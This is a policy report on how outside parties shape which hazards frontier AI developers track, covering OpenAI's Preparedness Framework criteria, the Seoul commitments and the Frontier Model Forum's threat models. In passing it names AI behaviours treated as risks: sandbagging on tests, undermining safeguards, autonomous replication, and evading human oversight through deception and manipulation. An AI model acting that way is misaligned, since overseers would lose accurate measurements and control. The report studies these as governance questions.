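# Outside Input into Which Hazards Frontier AI Developers Track

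## What a developer's risk list is and how outsiders could change it

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose general-purpose AI models are among the most capable. Many publish a safety framework, a policy in which the company names a few severe risks, states how capable a model would have to be before each risk becomes serious, and commits to safeguards for models that reach that point. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company first piloted such a policy that September. METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025.

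A developer's risk list is the set of hazards that its framework commits it to assess. Most lists are short and similar. METR found that the three most common threats were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a minority of frameworks also cover unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. According to METR, Cohere's list covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, but not weapons. The usual selection is therefore a choice each company makes rather than a technical necessity, and outsiders can try to influence it.

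### Why the lists are short

When OpenAI lists a capability, it commits itself to measuring that capability at every covered release and to holding a model back if the safeguards fall short. It also sets a high threshold for listing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework, counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The stated reason is that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size. When OpenAI (2023) issued the first version, it wanted a "relatively compact" set of categories that it could test in depth. It called them the minimal set of tripwires for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, so the list did not cover everything that can go wrong with a chatbot.

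Most of the rest falls under ordinary product safety, such as usage policies, training a model to refuse harmful requests, and investigations of misuse. This work can be extensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, covers users under 18, mental-health conversations and hallucinations, all outside the chapter on preparedness. The two regimes differ in what happens after a bad result. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI cannot release a model that crosses a threshold on the risk list until the company judges the safeguards sufficient. The framework has no such rule for a poor score on hallucinations.

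### How a hazard gets onto the list

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, shows the procedure in some detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still sorts its capability tests under the framework's three categories. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds in it.

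The process starts when someone names a hazard. OpenAI's staff, with whatever experts they consult, then build a threat model, which is a worked-out account of who or what could cause the harm with a model, by which steps, and with which model abilities. OpenAI holds the result against five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path by which frontier AI enables a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
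3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in harm above the bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that kind of attacker. OpenAI offers the tools of 2021 as a baseline.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

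(The real order is less tidy. OpenAI calls the whole exercise a "holistic risk assessment", and nobody can judge plausibility or severity without some threat model already in hand.)

A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category. Version 2 has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

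Capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm can become Research Categories. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these, and may later make them tracked categories. There are five: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. Some of them do no direct damage. Sandbagging, for example, means a model deliberately underperforms on a test, which would distort the measurements that the tracked categories depend on.

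The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves the threat models. Senior management can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result, but nobody outside the company and its board has a vote.

Events in 2026 showed how listing a hazard can affect a model's development and release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. That was enough for it to pause internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September the company had firmer evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Astra was the first model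 that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, and the company delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

### One hazard that passes and one that fails

The following run-through is an illustration built from the published definitions. It does not reproduce OpenAI's internal reasoning.

Consider first a person with only basic technical training who uses a model to make a known biological weapon. This path is plausible, and OpenAI divides it into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It is measurable, at least roughly, because domain experts have written tests for each stage, including questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. An attack with a dangerous pathogen could kill thousands. The harm is net new if the novice could not have caused it with 2021 tools, and nobody can recall a pathogen after release. The hazard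 therefore meets the criteria. The High threshold follows almost directly from this threat model. A model reaches it by giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to 2021 tools. That comparison measures uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's ability to do harm over what was already available. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI rates both of its newest models High in this category.

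A chatbot that deepens mental-health crises among its users is a plausible hazard. It is partly measurable, since OpenAI already runs mental-health tests with simulated users, though a score on a simulated conversation does not directly predict deaths. It is arguably severe, because the definition in version 2 does not require the casualties to come from one event, so a small rate of grave injury across a very large user base might qualify. The last two criteria are harder to meet. People could find isolation and encouragement to self-harm online well before 2021, so a sceptic would deny that the outcome is net new. The harm also builds up over many separate conversations, and the company can retrain the model in the meantime. A single death is irremediable, but the criterion concerns the severe harm as a whole, so on the most natural reading the hazard does not meet it.

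A clinician who wanted this harm on a developer's risk list could bring excellent evidence of injury and still fail to get it added, because the dispute is over how new and how sudden the harm has to be, not how serious it is.

OpenAI's criteria favour hazards that a company can test for itself. Few harms are more severe than those from nuclear weapons, yet OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the tracked list to the research list in version 2. It reasons that the necessary expertise is classified, fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

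### Where outsiders can intervene

Outsiders can intervene earliest by naming a hazard that the developer has missed. In 2023 OpenAI called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continuing search for "unknown unknowns". Across the industry, outsiders have little opportunity to add missing hazards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

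Outsiders can also supply evidence about a hazard already under discussion. This evidence can fill in a missing step in a threat model or show that a test measures the wrong thing. Version 2 provides for feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government "where appropriate", which leaves OpenAI to decide when feedback is appropriate.

Influence over the criteria has a wider effect than influence over a single hazard, because the criteria also apply to every later hazard. OpenAI names only one outside source for its five criteria. In a footnote to version 2, it states that the framework of Meta, a competitor, partly informed them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has proposed its own four features of frontier risk.

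Testing gives outsiders a closer view of the model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found that an early variant, with its system-level filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026). Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. The finding changed a safeguard but not the risk list. Some testers now work inside OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first group.

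Finally, legislators can change what a developer must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does not track. It also covers much smaller disasters, starting at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But these rules added a second list without replacing the first. OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework as an addition and said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

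### What can change, and what counts as influence

Outside input can change a list in several ways. The examples below illustrate each kind of change but do not establish that outsiders caused it.

| Effect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | A new category enters the list | Several developers added sections on harmful manipulation or misalignment in 2025 |
| Sharpening | An existing category gets a better threat model or threshold | OpenAI separated AI self-improvement from the broader "model autonomy" |
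| Aligning | Companies' lists, or the rules behind them, grow alike | OpenAI drew on Meta's framework for its criteria |
| Placing elsewhere | The company accepts the hazard but handles it outside the framework | OpenAI moved persuasion to its usage rules and misuse investigations |
| No visible change | The published list stays as it was | Nuclear and radiological capabilities were still a subject for further research in OpenAI's documents of May 2026 |

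When a developer defines a hazard already on its list more specifically, the result can look like a new hazard. OpenAI's autonomy category already included AI research in 2023, and version 2 lists it more specifically as AI self-improvement.

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether an outsider caused a change, and the weakest is the order of events. In a 2023 statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said that external testers had examined GPT-4 before its release for cyber risk, help with weapons of mass destruction, and risks from tool use and self-replication. Weapons, cyber and replication all appeared in the company's first framework that December. This order is equally consistent with the testers having shaped the list and with OpenAI having asked them to look into hazards it already worried about.

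An acknowledgement in the developer's own document is better evidence, as long as it is specific. The footnote about Meta identifies both a source and what OpenAI took from it. But in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, OpenAI thanks "external researchers and industry peers" without naming any of them or tying them to a change. Companies also have a reason to give such thanks freely, because consultation makes a policy look sounder.

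The remaining test is whether another explanation would fit equally well. A developer might add a category because its own models improved, because a competitor moved first, or because a law was coming. The case for the Frontier Governance Framework is strong because OpenAI states outright that it wrote the document to meet legal requirements. SecureBio's case is also strong because the finding, the report to the company and the corrected variant all came within weeks, though OpenAI might have caught the weakness without help.

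Most cases are less clear than these because most consultation happens in private. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because an official who explains a nuclear threat model to a developer cannot publish the briefing. But developers also keep sparse records of ordinary revisions. Stelling and colleagues complain that without change logs and stated reasons, observers cannot easily distinguish a legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. The lack of records also makes it hard to see who requested each change. OpenAI publishes a change log with version 2, but the entries on the categories do not identify any outside proposer. Public evidence will therefore tend to show the influence of people who publish their proposals more than that of people who advise in confidence. When a list stays the same after a private consultation, readers of the published framework cannot tell whether the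 company rejected the advice or the advisers agreed with the existing list.

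## What companies promised in Seoul about outside input

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul. On its first day sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had one, but for most of the others this was a new obligation. The companies also made promises about the role of outsiders, so readers can compare the frameworks with a public standard.

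The first sixteen organisations to make the commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations joined in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues also treat 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA as bound by the commitments, which brings the total to twenty.

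### The wording on outsiders

The full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered clauses. Clause II deals with thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. The signatories agreed to define these thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds and to give specific examples of situations they would not tolerate.

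In Clause VIII, each company promises to explain how governments, civil society, academics and the public are involved in assessing its models' risks, judging whether its framework is adequate, and checking that it follows the framework. The clause includes the words "if at all", so a company that consulted nobody could comply by disclosing that.

The promise in clause II covers levels of risk, not which hazards a company tracks. Suppose a company has decided to track biological weapons and cyberattacks. If it asks its home government how much help with a pathogen would be too much, and sets its threshold accordingly, it has done what the clause requires. Clinicians who want it to track mental-health crises too have no role under the clause, because there is no threshold to discuss until the company has decided to track that hazard.

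In clause V the companies promise to take account of best practice, international standards and science on identifying risks. They also endorse external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, for "severe and novel threats". Either could bring an unlisted hazard to a company's attention, but the company would still decide alone whether to list it.

The text defines "home governments" (those of the countries where the companies are headquartered) but not "trusted actors", so a company could count its own industry body or a contractor it pays as trusted. The text also does not define "severe", although the framework is supposed to focus on severe risks.

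### The ministers' parallel promise

On 22 May, the day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 nations and the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which gives two examples of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight through getting around safeguards, manipulation and deception, or replicating and adapting without human permission. The examples do not include cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, and they mention manipulation only as a way for a model to escape control, not as something it could do for people running influence campaigns.

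The ministers planned to work with industry, civil society and academics on thresholds. They aimed further than the companies by also planning to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, which is close to deciding what belongs on a risk list. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* (2024) presented this as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds, but the ministers themselves stated only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

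The frameworks that developers published afterwards show no sign of shared thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's framework of August 2025 sets its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold, with casualties in the thousands. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define it. Since May 2026, OpenAI has had two thresholds, because its Frontier Governance Framework also covers smaller disasters.

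### What OpenAI discloses

In February 2025, just before the Paris summit, OpenAI reported on its progress in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. The company names METR and Apollo Research as partners in assessing frontier risks, and describes a network of red-teamers that includes individual experts, research institutions and civil society organisations. It also reports that the American and British government institutes had evaluated two of its models, o1-preview and o1.

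OpenAI's progress report gives much less detail about the framework itself. OpenAI lists "expert feedback" among the things it had gathered for a forthcoming revision, but doesn't say who the experts were, what they recommended or what it changed in response. It describes the revision as refinements to thresholds and mitigation strategies, "and more". Persuasion and all four kinds of CBRN threat were still on the tracked list at that point, but version 2 removed persuasion, nuclear and radiological risks two months later. The progress report gave no indication that the list was about to shrink, or whether any outsider had asked for that.

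OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 adds the European Commission and other government agencies to the sources of feedback named in version 2, which were academics, experts, industry bodies and the US government. The framework improves on clause II by connecting this feedback to OpenAI's choice of categories (cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control). But OpenAI keeps the qualification "where appropriate" and does not report what any of these bodies told it.

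In a separate one-paragraph section on external experts, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from experts and other stakeholders. Civil society and the public, both named in clause VIII, would have to count as "other stakeholders". The section on updates lists who may propose changes to the framework, and all of them hold posts at OpenAI or sit on its Safety Advisory Group. More usefully, OpenAI promises to publish a change log, with its justifications, within 30 days of any material update. If it does, later changes to the list of tracked hazards will at least come with a reason, though not necessarily with the name of whoever suggested them.

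### What other signatories disclose

Stelling and colleagues quote or summarise the parts of the other companies' frameworks that deal with outside input. The table covers the 2025 versions of five of these frameworks.

| Company | Provision for outsiders | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside input while it develops and conducts assessments of capabilities and safeguards; third-party compliance reviews | Reviews roughly once a year, of procedure only |
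| Google DeepMind | Research and information from industry forums inform its capability thresholds; outside advice on mitigations | The advice is optional |
| G42 | Expert advice on assessments of capabilities and safeguards; external audits of compliance | Advice "as deemed appropriate"; audits every year |
| Meta | External experts take part in risk management; threat-modelling exercises with experts can lead to new risk domains | "Where relevant"; no fixed schedule for the exercises |
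| xAI | Outside red-teamers may see unredacted versions of its publications | At xAI's discretion |

Most of this input comes after a company has chosen its hazards, when experts help measure a capability, test a safeguard or check that staff followed the procedure. Meta comes closest to using outside input to add hazards to its list, since its exercises could reveal what it calls "entirely new risk domains". None of the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote links a particular outsider's advice to a particular change.

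The clearest evidence of outside input into any of these documents is a footnote in a study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management. They disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, but they don't say which parts. Their scores are weak evidence of where it contributed, since SaferAI was grading a document it had worked on. G42 received 90% for its management risk committee and 90% for external audit, the highest marks in the industry on both. It received 25% for how well its framework covers the risks in the research literature, the same as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. If SaferAI had a large influence, it was probably on how G42 governs its risks rather than on how many it lists.

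### How graders have scored the disclosures

One of the same study's 65 criteria bears directly on the promise in clause II. It concerns risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. A high score requires a structured process for public input into that tolerance, and some conditions under which regulators must be consulted. For each criterion, a researcher compared the text of a company's framework with a checklist and chose one of seven values between 0% and 100%. Two other researchers reviewed all the scores for consistency. On this criterion, eleven of the twelve companies scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10%, for its references to research and industry forums.

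On the researchers' scale, 0% means that a framework does not mention the matter at all, which is a poor result for companies that had promised to explain how they chose their thresholds. But these zeros do not prove that eleven companies broke their promises. A structured public process is more than they promised in Seoul, and a risk tolerance is not quite the same as a threshold. The researchers also read only the frameworks, so OpenAI got no credit for anything in its progress report.

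Two other criteria relate more directly to which hazards companies list. The first is a commitment to have third parties search for unknown risks before release, on which Amazon scored 10% and every other company 0%. The second is independent review of a company's threat models, which describe dangers it already knows about. Companies were more willing to commit to this, and Anthropic, G42 and xAI each scored 50%.

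The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the Seoul promises as a whole, reported just after the Paris summit that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet at least one component. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with external testers. The progress report supports that credit, but the credit is for testing and is little evidence of who influenced the list of tracked hazards.

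### Was the loose wording worth it?

British officials defended the commitments mainly by pointing to who had signed. A spokesperson for the technology department told Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), that bringing in companies from the United States, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China set a precedent for global standards. The law firm Freshfields made a similar point in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, calling the participation of both Chinese and American companies particularly significant.

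Flexible wording plausibly helped to get those signatures. OpenAI, G42 and Zhipu.ai would probably not all have accepted the same list of trusted actors, because a body close to one company's government may look like a rival to another's. There is also a scientific case for flexibility, because nobody yet knows which risk-management practices will work for frontier AI, and a rigid rule written in 2024 might have locked in a bad practice.

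*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories without a published framework, including all three Chinese companies. By the end of 2025, nine of the eleven American signatories had published one, but only three of the nine from elsewhere had (Cohere, G42 and Naver). The companies with published frameworks are therefore a much less international group than the full list of signatories, whose breadth officials had praised.

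Critics also object that nobody can check a promise this loose. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes independent reviews, on the grounds that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. But a reviewer needs a definite commitment to test, and no auditor could find OpenAI in breach of a statement that it "may" solicit input. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but told Computer Weekly at the time that regulation would have to accompany them.

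Voluntary promises can still be worth making. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight earlier pledges, using only what the companies had made public. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored 83%. The results suggest outsiders can grade voluntary pledges if companies disclose enough.

On balance the objection is stronger, because the signatories could have kept their freedom to choose advisers and still agreed to publish, with each revision, whom they had consulted, about what, and what they changed. The need for secrecy would justify withholding some of the advice, especially on weapons, but rarely the adviser's name. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and two government institutes without revealing anything dangerous.

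The Seoul text contains a promise of this more definite kind. Companies agreed to explain publicly any change in their approach, and Stelling and colleagues could tell who had done so. Anthropic published extensive reasons when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without clear justification. Among other things, xAI removed a commitment in its February 2025 draft to have outside red teams test its safeguards.

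## The Frontier Model Forum's shared threat models

The Seoul commitments let each company decide whom to treat as a trusted actor. One obvious choice was the Frontier Model Forum, which four of the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had launched in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the day before the signing in Seoul. The Forum is partly an outside influence on each of these companies, because it brings in five competitors and the specialists they invite, but to everyone else it is an industry body.

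### Who does the work

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit funded by member fees, and representatives of the member companies sit on its board. It has a policy against lobbying. It focuses on "significant risks to public safety and security" and gives CBRN and advanced cyber threats as examples. xAI and the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul are not members.

The Forum divides its technical work into workstreams, including ones for biology, cyberattacks, nuclear security, the security of the models themselves, and safety frameworks. Much of the expertise comes from member companies' staff. The security workstream, for instance, began by convening the members' cybersecurity experts, according to the Forum's *Advancing Frontier AI Safety*. Outside specialists join by invitation. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page describes work with virologists, microbiologists and experts in pandemic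 preparedness, as well as the members' biosecurity staff. Domain experts review the resulting material for dangerous details before release, so the public sees the finished briefs but not the discussions behind them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists eighteen issue briefs up to July 2026. Judging by their titles, five are about biology and none is about manipulation, mental health or discrimination. The brief closest to autonomy is about whether developers can monitor a model's written reasoning.

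### What qualifies a risk

The Forum's fullest account of what belongs in a safety framework is a technical report of June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It gives four features that make a risk suitable:

1. Heightened marginal risk: the model makes the harm more likely or more accessible than existing tools such as search engines do.
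2. Severity and scale: many people could suffer severe harm, or the economic damage could reach tens of billions of dollars.
3. Credibility: there is a believable path to extreme harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
4. Velocity and irreversibility: the harm could be instantaneous or impossible to reverse, usually without enough warning for developers to react.

These are close to the five criteria that OpenAI had published two months earlier, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework.

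| OpenAI, April 2025 | Forum, June 2025 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Credibility | The Forum explicitly admits low-probability risks |
| Measurable | No equivalent | A risk can qualify before anyone knows how to test for it |
| Severe | Severity and scale | OpenAI's economic bar is ten times higher |
| Net new | Heightened marginal risk | OpenAI offers the tools of 2021 as a baseline; the Forum sets no date |
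| Instantaneous or irremediable | Velocity and irreversibility | The Forum adds the lack of warning signs |

The lack of a measurability criterion matters most for autonomous AI. The Forum concedes that this area lacks established methods of assessment, so strictly requiring risks to be measurable might have excluded much of it. The Forum's lower threshold for economic damage could also matter, since a cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would be severe enough under its definition but not under OpenAI's. However, the Forum describes its report as a survey of common practice, and members remain free to use their own definitions.

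The Forum also explains why it leaves other risks out. It says that countries generally agree about the dangers in safety frameworks, and that international law already covers some of them, whereas with other AI risks "cultural factors might shape how they are perceived". It adds that this agreement makes the listed risks well suited to methods from safety engineering, such as fixed thresholds.

This is reasonable for some hazards. Governments disagree about what counts as hateful speech or improper political persuasion, and a single technical threshold would hide that disagreement. But the argument doesn't explain very well why the Forum lists some hazards and leaves out others. Child sexual exploitation is a crime almost everywhere, and Cohere lists it, yet it is not one of the Forum's domains. Autonomous behaviour is one of them, although the Forum calls those risks "entirely novel" and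 no settled body of international law covers them. The four features, especially speed and irreversibility, probably explain the exclusions better than cultural differences do.

### From a broad danger to a testable scenario

The Forum describes two ways to start threat modelling. Analysts may begin with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a frontier model could help someone cause it. They may also begin with something a model can do and work out the possible harms. The Forum recommends doing both, since each approach can reveal paths to harm that the other misses.

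Researchers then examine the promising cases through forecasting studies, expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies. For example, they might narrow a general worry about chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill making a known agent. They work out which tasks the attacker would have to complete, which model abilities would help, and which other tools the attacker would need. A developer can then decide what to test and where to put safeguards.

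Outside experts can contribute at almost every step, and the Forum notes that some developers consult people from fields beyond the risks they already cover. It recommends using the four features to judge whatever these people bring up.

The Forum reports an emerging consensus on three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human intentions and systems that rapidly improve themselves. The Forum calls this a consensus although members' frameworks each covered "two or more" of the three domains, not necessarily all of them. Meta's framework at the time, for example, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not autonomy.

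### Who leads whom

In his December 2025 *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, Chris Meserole wrote that the Forum had "played a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". The Forum cannot have played a major role in the original lists of hazards, because Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, a month before the Forum announced Meserole as its director.

Autonomy is a better test because the Forum changed its position on it. In November 2024, the Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* advised developers to cover CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It mentioned increasingly autonomous systems as a possible addition, but said "there is not broad consensus yet" on further domains. Seven months later, the Forum included autonomy among the three domains.

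| Date | Who | Position on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Includes early autonomous capabilities in its first framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Tracks "model autonomy", including AI research |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Lists autonomy and machine-learning research |
| November 2024 | Forum | Sees no broad consensus |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Microsoft | Amazon lists automated AI research; Microsoft lists advanced autonomy |
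| June 2025 | Forum | Reports an emerging consensus |

The three members that had frameworks in November 2024 already covered some form of autonomy, and the Forum's brief cites all three documents. The most likely reason for its caution is that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had not yet published theirs, and the Forum could hardly announce a consensus among six companies while three were still deciding. Once five of the six covered autonomy, the Forum followed them and said so.

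The Forum may instead have influenced its members on CBRN and cyber. It recommended both about three months before Amazon, Meta and Microsoft issued their first frameworks, and all three companies included cyberattacks and at least chemical and biological weapons. Their staff had presumably discussed the brief, which the Forum presents as a preliminary consensus among members. But the companies could have copied both categories from OpenAI's 2023 framework, so the timing is consistent with the Forum's influence but doesn't prove it. By February 2026, every member's framework listed advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

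The four features also look more like a summary of members' work than a source for it. OpenAI published first and credited Meta in a footnote, and the Forum's report quotes Meta's emphasis on "net new" outcomes. All three texts may have grown out of the same private conversations. If so, the Forum was useful as a meeting place, and outsiders cannot tell whose idea it was.

Members also track hazards outside the Forum's domains of consensus. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, three months after the Forum had left it out of those domains.

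### Did the nuclear workstream add a hazard?

Nuclear risk was a plausible addition. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft already had thresholds for all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but Meta covered only chemical and biological ones, and OpenAI had just moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its research list. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) points out that AI developers and nuclear security experts had had little contact.

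The two wrote their report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a non-governmental research organisation. The centre used funding from the Forum to hold two virtual meetings between the communities, in July and October 2025, along with individual consultations. Participants discussed which AI abilities would most help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility, how nuclear risk assessment differs from work on cyber or infrastructure security, and who could put safeguards in place.

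OpenAI had given the need for classified expertise as one reason for not tracking nuclear risk. The experts' most useful contribution was to reply, in effect, that developers can assess this risk without knowing how to build a bomb. A terrorist group's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, which is kept in guarded facilities, so developers can study whether a model would help someone defeat that security. The experts considered three phases of an attack (choosing a target, planning, and execution) and expected AI to help mostly with the first two, by piecing together large amounts of public information that few people could process unaided.

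The new threat model weakened the case for a separate nuclear category, though. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026) concluded that AI might speed up existing threats more than it created new ones. Experts repeatedly told the Forum that the dangers resembled those to critical infrastructure in general, which a developer may already cover under cyberattacks. The paper suggested that protecting facilities better might be more appropriate than focusing on the models' capabilities. Some participants in Vienna also doubted that the newest models add much, since older software can also sift large amounts of data.

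The workstream made the nuclear threat model more precise, but it placed much of the responsibility outside the AI companies. VCDNP, the Vienna centre, says explicitly that the burden of mitigation will fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community. This conclusion is convenient for the companies that paid for the meetings, but the reasoning is sound, because a chatbot cannot supply plutonium. The project left out facilities that hold highly radioactive sources, so developers learn little from it about radiological weapons, which OpenAI groups with nuclear weapons in a category it was still only researching in May 2026.

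### One biological threshold in six versions

Every member already tracked biological threats, so the Forum could only refine that category. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) followed discussions among members and with unnamed people from academia and government. It found that six frameworks contained variations on one threshold: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift".

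The versions differ in whom the model helps and what counts as the alternative.

| Member | Who gets the help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A person who is not a subject expert | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | Someone with a basic science or technical background | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | A low-resourced actor | No stated baseline |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Existing tools and resources |
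| Microsoft | Medium-skilled actors at its High level, low-skilled ones at Critical | Currently available tools, including open-weight models |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |

The choice of baseline can decide the result. If ten models are released one after another, each making an attack slightly easier than the last, none of them adds much compared with the tools available the day before its release, but the tenth may be very dangerous compared with the tools available in 2021. The Forum calls this problem "risk creep" in its June report. A fixed baseline year avoids it, but the comparison becomes less informative as the world changes, and a company that sticks to an old baseline may hold back a model whose abilities are already available elsewhere. The Forum leaves the choice open in its biology brief.

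It also leaves "significant" undefined. Members use that word or a similar one, such as "meaningful" or "material", and each company judges for itself how much help is too much. Two companies could get the same score from the same test on the same model and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the shared threshold.

According to the brief, no single test can settle the question, so developers should look for strong performance in several areas: generating ideas for a threat, acquiring materials, design and troubleshooting, release, and autonomous biological research. The Forum also cautions that information alone may not be enough, because an attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. Crossing the threshold should therefore lead to further assessment or safeguards rather than be taken as proof that an attack is feasible.

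It is hard to say how much this sharpened any developer's framework. OpenAI had published its novice threshold in April, and Anthropic's version was older still, so the brief mainly records what members had already written. It does show them exactly where their definitions differ. The Frontier Model Forum's later *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) goes further into the threat model itself. It warned that an AI agent combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that tests of either one alone would miss. This gives developers something new to test within a category they already track.

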